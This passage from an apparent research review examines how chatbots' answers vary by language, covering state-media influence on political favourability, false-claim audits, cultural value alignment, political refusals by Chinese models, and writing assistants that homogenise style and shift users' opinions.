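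The 75.3% figure does not measure how large the differences were, because the raters had to choose even when two answers were nearly the same. If every Chinese answer were only slightly more favourable, the figure could approach 100%. The comparison also has no neutral baseline, so it cannot show whether the Chinese answers are too favourable, the English answers too harsh, or both.

The researchers then used AI models as judges so they could test more chatbots. The larger model from each company showed the effect more often: 84.0% for GPT-4o versus 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus versus 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. The effect evidently does not go away as models become more capable.

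People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China than people who write in English, whether or not the state tells them what to write. The training experiment partly supports this explanation, since even general Chinese web pages made Llama 2 more favourable to China. But several of the commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism alone would not lead Chinese writers to praise North Korea, but Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments.

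Because researchers' questions may differ from those that ordinary people ask, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free use of a chatbot. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and every model was again more favourable in Chinese.

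The researchers estimate that 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese conversations were about Chinese politics. They classified 98 of these by hand: 46 asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 sought information or an opinion. Slanted text may therefore reach people who never used the chatbot. WildChat's users were volunteers and may not be typical. The researchers scored new answers to the users' questions rather than the ones they originally received, so nobody knows whether the users believed what they read. None of the six studies measured anyone's opinion before and after an answer.

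### Press freedom in 37 countries

To test whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. One government's media policy therefore affects most of the text in each language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language, covering the country, its institutions and its leaders. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles.

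The local-language answer was more often the more favourable one in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the two languages were about even or the local-language answers were more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Some have little text online, and a model might write blander and therefore more favourable answers in their languages. The researchers tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. If blandness explained the result, answers about these two countries should have been more favourable too, but there was generally no such pattern, apart from somewhat more favourable answers about China. The main result also held with other measures of media freedom, and when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the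 language of comparison, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

These checks make a general language problem less likely, but they cannot show whether the cause is scripted news, censorship, fear or real popularity. Each of these would result in more praise of the government and less criticism in text written in that language. The cause matters to developers because deleting scripted articles would not recover criticism that people were too afraid to publish.

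The effect was much smaller for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians. The 70% rule excludes languages that many countries share, such as Arabic, Spanish and French. India is in the group with the least press freedom, but its result applies only to questions in Hindi, not to the many that Indians ask in English.

The models in these studies were out of date by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the researchers ran the studies again with newer models. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries, so the result is not limited to early chatbots.

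### Why a foreign chatbot can carry the user's own government's message

Someone in Hanoi who asks ChatGPT in Vietnamese about Vietnam's government may receive that government's own view from an American product. The model learned about Vietnamese politics partly from Vietnamese text, and the government controls much of what people can publish in Vietnamese. Concern about foreign-built chatbots usually centres instead on the company that makes them or the government that regulates it. There is some reason for this, as DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions that Waight and colleagues asked.

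Users may trust the answer more because it does not look like state media. It carries no newspaper's name and comes from a company the government does not own. People who have read the same claims for years may also hardly notice them.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, stresses in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies want to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind when they took control of the media. Governments may start to use media control for this purpose now that they know it could influence chatbots' answers.

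A chatbot can carry the message of a government other than the user's own. About 29% of Chinese speakers live outside mainland China, including in Taiwan. In the training experiment, Chinese state text strongly affected answers in traditional characters, which Taiwan uses.

American information can also displace local information. Waight and colleagues asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries. Where a country's official advice differed from American advice, the models gave the American answer 51% to 69% of the time. They gave the country's own answer more often when most speakers of the language lived there. The questions did not name a country, so a parent who mentioned one might get better advice. Still, the same chatbot could give users their own government's account of politics and another government's medical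 advice.

A government's influence on chatbot answers in a language probably depends on how much text from other sources is available in that language. Li and colleagues measured state media's share of web pages in 114 languages. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but separated them from outlets whose editorial line a government controls.

| Language | State media's share of pages (%) | Share of those pages from controlled outlets (%) |
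|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 |

A large share of state media does not by itself imply propaganda, as the Norwegian figure shows. The controlled outlets may also belong to a government other than the speakers' own. Since 2025, the classification has counted the American government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled, so the Uyghur figure may combine American-funded news with the Chinese government's.

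Among English state media pages, the share from controlled rather than independent outlets also rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages for training. State media of any kind makes up only about 0.2% of English pages, so this change probably matters little in English, but it could matter much more in a language with few other sources.

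Developers can try to correct for this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filter Russian-language text on certain topics because Russian law suppresses opposing views on them. Filtering can reduce one-sided text, but someone has to choose the topics, and it cannot add the missing views.

Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a chatbot from finding state media when it searches the web. Li and colleagues tested the effect of these sources by giving four models state media articles to consult before answering questions about disputed territories such as Crimea. A country's articles shifted answers towards that country's claims. Answers differed more between languages when the models consulted only outlets from the country whose language the question was in. They were more consistent when the models could draw on outlets from all the countries involved.

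Articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreigners, had a stronger effect than articles in the national language. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the English articles were more one-sided or because the models relied more on English text. All four models are now old, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

Audits could separate the effect of search from that of training if they recorded who controls each source a chatbot cites. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* does this for Persian-language answers about Iran, distinguishing Iranian state outlets from licensed newspapers, foreign-funded broadcasters, opposition groups and independent media. About 7% of the citations fitted no category, and most of these led to recently registered, anonymous Persian sites.

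### Two tests of false claims

Favourability is partly a matter of judgement, but Lin and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten claims that were simply false. Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread the claims. For each one, they asked a neutral question and a question that assumed the claim was true. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English ones.

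These figures come from 220 answers in each language, but only ten claims. The gap is about 20 answers, and each claim accounts for 22 answers per language, so a single claim that every chatbot got wrong in Mandarin and none got wrong in English could have produced all of it. The gap appeared both for claims about Taiwan (38% in Mandarin and 33% in English) and for claims about the West (25% and 15%), which is somewhat reassuring.

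Results for individual chatbots are even less reliable. Meta AI's rate of false answers rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, but that is an increase from two answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi all did worse in English.

The subject of the question made more difference than its language. English answers about Taiwan contained falsehoods more often than Mandarin answers about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media rarely covers local news in Taiwan, so Chinese state media supplies many of the sources a chatbot can find. If they are right, English speakers are also exposed to falsehoods when they ask about places that get little coverage in English.

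The chatbots also used Chinese officials' stock phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", in 18% of Mandarin answers and 7% of English ones. This fits the evidence that models have memorised state phrases, but the count does not separate answers that adopt a phrase from answers that quote it.

State control of the press may not explain the whole language gap. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier NewsGuard audit of seven languages, found that chatbots made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. Most Spanish speakers live in countries where the government does not control the press the way China's does. Chatbots may also have weaker safeguards, or fewer fact-checks to draw on, in languages other than English.

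*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published by the American public broadcaster NPR in August 2026, reports a much better result. Chatbots debunked false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. NewsGuard supplied the claims and helped run this test too.

| | July test | August test |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 11, including DeepSeek and Mistral | The six most used in the United States |
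| Languages | English and Mandarin | English |
| False claims | 10, all pro-China, half about Taiwan | 15, from Russia, China and Iran |
| Failure | Repeating the false claim | Repeating it, or giving a muddled answer |
| Compared with | The same questions in English | Search engines |
| Failure rate | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin | About 25% |

In English, the two tests found almost the same failure rate. The chatbots in the August test may have done slightly better, since that test also counted muddled answers as failures. That would be unsurprising, because the July test included DeepSeek, Mistral and You.com, which had the highest failure rates in the two languages combined, at 38% to 40%.

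The reports differ mainly because they compare the chatbots with different things. Lin and Blachez compare Mandarin answers with English ones, which makes the chatbots look bad, while NPR compares chatbots with search engines, which makes the chatbots look good. Search engines failed more often than chatbots, even though a search engine counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

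A Google spokesperson told NPR that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. That objection applies to both tests, which show how chatbots respond when a user brings up a falsehood but not how often users do so.

Neither test compared a chatbot with a search engine in Mandarin, which would be the useful comparison for someone who reads mainly Mandarin. If state content dominates the Mandarin web as much as Lin and Blachez describe, Mandarin search results are probably poor too. A chatbot that repeats a third of the falsehoods could be worse than the English version and still be better than the search engine it replaces.

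## Whose values chatbots express when asked in other languages

People also ask chatbots about nonpolitical matters, such as whether to move abroad against a parent's wishes or stay in an unhappy marriage. The answers depend on values, which large surveys have measured in most countries. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same survey questions and see which country's respondents gave the most similar answers.

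### Measuring cultural distance

Most studies use the World Values Survey, which has interviewed large, representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories. Researchers pick questions that make sense for a chatbot and leave out those about the respondent's own health or neighbourhood. They ask the model each question with the survey's answer options, often in several wordings. They then convert the model's answers and each country's results to the same scale, calculate the distance between them and average it over all the questions.

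Suppose 70% of people in a country say that obedience is an important quality in a child, and 30% say it is not. A chatbot says in English that it is not. On a scale from 0 (everyone gave the chatbot's answer) to 1 (nobody did), its distance from the country is 0.70. The user then mentions coming from that country, and the chatbot says that obedience is important. The distance falls to 0.30, so the improvement is:

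0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

A chatbot that gives a single answer cannot reach a distance of zero unless everyone in the country agrees. A short distance means only that the chatbot resembles the average respondent, not that its answer is good.

Some studies instead combine ten answers into a position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which political scientists use to compare countries. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. Cultural distance is the length of the straight line between the model's point and a country's.

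### Early findings and newer models

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked one of Anthropic's models 2,556 survey questions. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, the model strongly favoured one option while people's answers varied more. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

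*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used the map to compare five GPT models with 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and its average distance from a country was 2.42.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test in English on 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the French Mistral and three small versions of China's Qwen. They could place ten on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. This is a weaker result than finding that the models are close to Finland, because that half also contains Uruguay.

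The exact positions were unreliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative, one model's position shifted by 2.4 units, which equals GPT-4o's average distance from a country. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, chance and wording caused more variation than the choice of model, so it is hard to say which models are more Western. The results are still consistent with a shared Western lean, because models that lean the same way differ little from each other.

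Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, how appropriate people find 150 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular setting. They compared the answers with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. When the question named no society, the models' ratings resembled those they gave for the United States, which differed from what Americans reported. The United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. When the same ratings were compared with the survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness.

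### The language of the question and the user's nationality

A chatbot's answer may depend on the language of the question, on what it has been told about the user's nationality, and on who built it. Studies often change two of these at once, for example by asking in Arabic and telling the model to answer as an Egyptian.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, separated the effect of language from that of nationality. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and Spanish in Colombia. They asked each question in several versions in the local language. One version did not mention a country. The others said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as a person from there (a persona), or asked it to predict what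 such a person would say. The table shows how much closer the answers to each version came to local opinion than the same model's answer to the plain question in English, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
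| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Switching language changed many answers but, on average, didn't bring them closer to the views of that language's speakers. Naming the country helped a little, and asking for a prediction usually helped most. Even then, GPT-5.4's distance fell only from 0.34 to 0.27. Most users write in their own language and never ask a chatbot to predict their compatriots' views, so the two left-hand columns are the best guide to the answers they get.

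In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté likewise found that naming a culture improved the match more than changing the language did, and that doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. One reason may be that models have learned more about a place than their answers reflect. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) found that models often give English-centred answers in other languages, but give much better local answers when the prompt describes the cultural context.

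Naming a country can also produce a caricature. About 31% of Russians told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, but when Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would respond, it gave that answer a probability of 74%. In the map study, telling GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian brought its answers closer to Jordan's, cutting the distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but telling it to answer as a Finn moved them further from Finland's, raising the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

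For everyday norms, by contrast, Eriksson and colleagues found that the models usually underestimated differences between societies, putting them at less than half their real size. The models were better at identifying which societies disapprove of kissing and flirting than which disapprove of talking or reading a newspaper. Wedgwood and colleagues similarly saw the largest improvements on religion and the smallest on matters such as trust in institutions. Models seem to have learned the differences that people write about most, and may exaggerate some of them, while missing those that few people write about.

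Writing in the local language also helped the models match everyday norms, but only modestly. It could not help where two countries share a language but differ in their norms. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced the difference in English or Arabic.

### Political scores in English, Spanish and French

The effect of language on chatbots' answers to political questions varies by model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models in October 2026 with the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and social views from libertarian to authoritarian. The main test did not assign the models a nationality or political identity. The table gives the economic scores.

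| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Every model's answers stayed on the economic left in all three languages, but asking in French shifted GPT-3.5's to the right and GPT-5.2's to the left. An English audit of an old model would therefore be a poor guide to how a new one answers in French.

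Levy Yeyati and colleagues used independent machine translations to check whether the official translations had caused the shifts, and 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. Rewording had a larger effect. When they paraphrased the statements in all three languages, GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. Paraphrasing the English statements alone changed four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as most of the differences between languages. The French shifts held up better, but a difference of a point or two between languages could easily come from the wording.

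Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite two studies that differ on how much language matters. Weeber and others, using statements from voting-advice websites, found very few differences across five Western European languages. Helwe and others found that changing the language moved political scores about two and a half times as far as changing an assigned nationality. Helwe's team measured how far answers moved, while Wedgwood and colleagues' table shows whether answers moved towards local opinion, so the Helwe result does not necessarily contradict the finding that nationality matters more for values. Helwe's team also relied on machine translation, so some of the movement may come from translation errors.

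In a side exercise, Levy Yeyati and colleagues told the models to answer as supporters of five Argentine political camps, including *peronistas* and *libertarios*. Qwen's scores, which had barely differed between languages without personas, now differed clearly for four of the five camps. Mistral's scores had differed clearly without personas but did not with them. Researchers therefore cannot measure the effects of language and persona separately and add them together.

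### The developer

To isolate the developer's influence, researchers need to compare models from different companies in the same language. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positive the writer seemed about the person.

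The models' answers varied with both the language used and the developer's region. Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while Russian models were relatively favourable to those associated with traditional morality and nationalisation. The regional averages may still include some effect of language, because each model answered only in the languages it supports.

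The most striking contrast in the study is between American models writing in English and Chinese models writing in Chinese, which differ in both country of origin and language. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Someone in Brazil choosing between ChatGPT and DeepSeek would write to both in Portuguese, so this contrast probably overstates the difference they would see.

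A developer's country is also only a rough guide to a chatbot's values. In English, Google's Gemini rated progressive figures more favourably than xAI's Grok did, although both companies are American. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model, which serves mainly the Chinese market. Buyl and colleagues conclude that models reflect their creators' worldview, but the 19 models they studied are now old, and their study cannot distinguish deliberate choices from differences in training text.

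### Do survey answers predict what a chatbot says in conversation?

Few people ask a chatbot to choose from a list of survey answers. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites the standard criticism, made by Röttger and others in 2024, that a model forced to pick an option can answer differently than it would when writing freely, and that its answer can change with small variations in the prompt. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answer differed from the original for 25 of 29 reworded prompts, though typically by only about a point. Tao and colleagues themselves warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in everyday use.

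Averaging over many wordings reduces the noise, but it cannot show that survey answers resemble what models say in conversation. Buyl and colleagues instead let the models write freely, without telling them the test was about politics. Each model then rates its own text by choosing from fixed options. Self-rating is a weakness, because a model biased in someone's favor may rate a flattering description as neutral.

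Another reply is to test models on the kind of advice people actually ask for. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026), Won and Hu took 600 questions about friends, family, partners and colleagues from an English-language forum, translated them into 12 languages and collected answers from eight models. They also gave the models the English questions and told them to answer in English as a native speaker of each language.

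In one example, a woman complains that her boyfriend answers every criticism with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him she hoped he would not hear her words as an attack. In English, when writing as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility. Won and Hu also had the models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. The models chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in English without a persona, 32.3% in English with the native-speaker persona, and 28.8% in the other languages. The persona therefore produced only about a third of the drop seen when the language changed.

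Language therefore affects the practical advice chatbots give, and researchers cannot study this effect by asking them for accented English. But Won and Hu did not ask speakers of the 12 languages what they would advise, so the gentler answer in Korean may or may not be closer to what Korean speakers would say. The dilemmas also came from an English-language forum and may not be the ones Koreans or Iranians would raise.

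In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to compare chatbots' advice with local values. Three models advised users from ten countries on dilemmas such as arranged marriage, and two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). According to the paper, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on average, with Japan the only exception.

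This comparison is unreliable. Wedgwood and colleagues, who worked with the same wave of the survey, list the item that the paper uses for women's roles under trust in institutions, and the item it uses for divorce under traditional authority. Jeripity Venkata therefore seems to have compared advice about marriage and careers with opinions on other subjects, which undermines both the 0.76 figure and the Japanese exception.

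The paper's test of language does not depend on those items. Each user stated the same country in English and in the local language. Switching to the local language had small effects with no common direction. It made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more group-oriented and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist, and it did not clearly change GPT-5.4's.

The criticism gives strong reason to doubt precise scores, but much less reason to doubt that language and developer affect answers, since that effect also appears in free text. None of these studies tests whether a model that scores as individualist on a survey gives individualist advice. Whether users adopt the values in such advice is a separate question that requires experiments on people.

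### Models built for a region

Buyl and colleagues suggest that their findings may encourage governments to support home-grown models that better reflect local views. Some regional models differ from the American ones. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative and nationalist extreme of the 19 models. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was near the progressive extreme in French and Spanish. But the study compares models with each other, not with public opinion, so Jais could be more conservative than American models and still be far from what most Emiratis think.

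Wedgwood and colleagues compared three regional models with public opinion. The table shows how much closer each model came to local opinion when asked to predict a local person's answer than when simply asked the question in English.

| Respondents | Regional model | Its improvement | GPT-5.4's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | Jais-2 | −0.022 | 0.114 |
| India (in Hindi) | Airavata | 0.031 | 0.093 |
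| Russia | YandexGPT-5-Lite | 0.010 | 0.081 |

The regional models did better in some other versions of the test. When told to answer as a Russian, YandexGPT improved by 0.020 and GPT-5.4 by 0.012. But these improvement scores are a poor measure of how faithful a model is to local values, because a regional model whose plain answers are already close to local opinion has little room to improve compared with an American model that starts far away. The remaining distance from local opinion is a better measure, but the scores do not show it. The regional models are also much smaller. Jais-2 and YandexGPT-5-Lite each have eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), while Qwen3, the only large model in the test whose name gives its size, has 235 billion.

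Saudi and Chinese developers built AceGPT by training an existing model further on Arabic text. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the cultural map because it refused to answer the question on national pride. When they filled in a neutral answer for illustration, the model's nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. However, they asked every question in English, which limits what the result shows about an Arabic model. They also cite Naous and others, who found that even models trained only on Arabic tended to assume a Western setting.

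Training on local text improves a model's knowledge of a place, as Takase and Honda found for Japan, but there is little evidence so far that it brings the model's values closer to those of the people there. A convincing test would ask a regional model and a foreign-built model of similar size the same questions in the local language, then compare how far each model's answers are from local opinion.

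### What Chinese-built models decline to say

Chinese-built models refuse some political questions outright. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese about 646 politically sensitive topics. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which came from a filter on DeepSeek's own online service. Anyone can download the model and run it without this filter, but refusals learned in training would remain.

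Overall refusal rates can hide which topics a chatbot refuses. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of English requests and 2.7% of Chinese requests based on Wikipedia articles. The rates are low because most Wikipedia articles are harmless, but DeepSeek often refused requests on topics sensitive in China. Refusals in English more often concerned freedom of speech and liberalism in China, while those in Chinese more often concerned the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

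For other models, the language makes a bigger difference. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused the same questions in Chinese or steered the answer towards the official line. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered all 32 English questions on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. In Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia could therefore get less information from the same model than a neighbour who writes in English.

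A steered answer is harder to notice than a refusal because the reply is fluent and the user cannot see what it leaves out. Audits that count only refusals miss steered answers.

These silences seem to be specific to Chinese politics. Qwen3 gave usable answers to at least 96% of Wedgwood and colleagues' questions on religion, gender, democracy and other values. Some American models answered less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about 80% when the prompt mentioned the user's country, and most of its refusals were in Arabic. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, a small version of Meta's Llama refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable in any of 30 wordings. Someone in Cairo may therefore find that a Chinese chatbot answers a moral question that an American one refuses.

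All three audits of refusals on Chinese politics used Chinese, English or both. DeepSeek's largest market shares outside China are in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where people are more likely to write in Russian or Spanish. Refusals differ so much between English and Chinese that results from either language can't reliably predict what those users can learn about China.

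## Writing help, homogenisation and the worry about cultural erosion

When a chatbot suggests wording for an email or an essay, people often use it under their own name. This can make writers in different countries sound more alike, even if none of them changes their mind.

### Indians and Americans with the same assistant

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this on 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans an assistant that suggested up to ten words at a time in grey text, as Gmail does. The suggestions came from GPT-4o,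 OpenAI's latest model at the time of the experiment in 2024, and the researchers did not instruct it to favour American examples.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per task, Indians | 278 | 180 |
| Seconds per task, Americans | 232 | 161 |
| Similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Essays a program matched to the right country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
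| The same, leave emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions cut the time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, which was not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that Americans gained more productivity, but this advantage appears only when they divide each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions and wrote more slowly to begin with, and either fact alone would lower their score on this measure.

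The researchers also report that Indians had to edit suggestions in more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%) and infer that the suggestions suited them less well. With 260 tasks, the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on style is better. To measure similarity, Agarwal and colleagues converted each essay into a long list of numbers representing its content and wording, then compared the lists. With suggestions, Indian and American essays on the same topic became more alike by 0.44 standard deviations. This could mean that Indians wrote more like Americans, Americans wrote more like Indians, or both wrote more like GPT-4o, so the researchers also compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American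 essays, and American essays 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian ones. The essays fairly clearly converged, but a pull towards American writing in particular is less certain, because both of these effects are small and the researchers did not test whether one is larger than the other.

The leave emails mention no festivals or dishes, so a program has to tell the two countries apart by style. It was right for 60% of the emails written with the assistant's suggestions, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". The assistant had removed most of the difference in style, though there were only 65 such emails. Correcting grammar does not explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. Vocabulary may be part of the explanation, since Indians who wrote alone repeated words more than Americans did, and this difference disappeared with suggestions. Each Indian essay therefore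 used more varied words, while the two countries' essays became more alike.

Essays written with suggestions also lost some local detail. One Indian writer who described Diwali without help mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", though that essay still mentioned lamps and fireworks. An unassisted essay on biryani covered the Malabar style, nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

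There is less evidence that the assistant changed what people chose to write about. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. Three of the 36 Indians who used the assistant wrote about sushi, compared with none of the 24 who didn't, but the share who chose Christmas was almost the same (14% with the assistant and 13% without). Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the essays written with the assistant and 54% of those written without it, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small.

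Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, gave similar tasks and the same model to 149 Indians and Americans. Indians again relied on it more, with suggestions supplying 44% of their text, compared with 18% for Americans. This experiment cannot confirm the shift in style because every participant had an assistant. Both experiments were also conducted in English, and their Indian participants were users of an English-language survey site.

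### Work emails in Japanese

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) analyses emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first one alone. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect, full of apologies and polite requests, for the other. Sakai and colleagues counted these markers of indirectness per 100 words. The table shows how the count changed from the first email.

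| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| Americans | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that writers kept most of the draft. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from it, so the emails were bound to resemble it, and the change was bound to be largest for people whose own style differed most from it. Still, convergence does not have to be towards American style, since an indirect assistant changed Americans' emails at least as much as a direct one changed Japanese emails.

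The effect on Japanese writers is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose the drafts that differed most in style, and for one of the three situations, the direct draft shown to Japanese participants was a translation of Gemini's reply to an English prompt. When prompted in Japanese, the models wrote more indirectly, with 10.5 markers per 100 words instead of 7.8. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore usually get something closer to local custom.

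### From the wording to the writer's opinion

In these experiments, people could have accepted the wording without believing it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that later work on opinions builds on. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, another had suggestions from GPT-3 under hidden instructions to praise social media, and a third had suggestions from GPT-3 under hidden instructions to criticise it.

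Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side in a given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who wrote fastest followed the assistant most, but those who took four to six minutes also leaned its way. Most people did not notice the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

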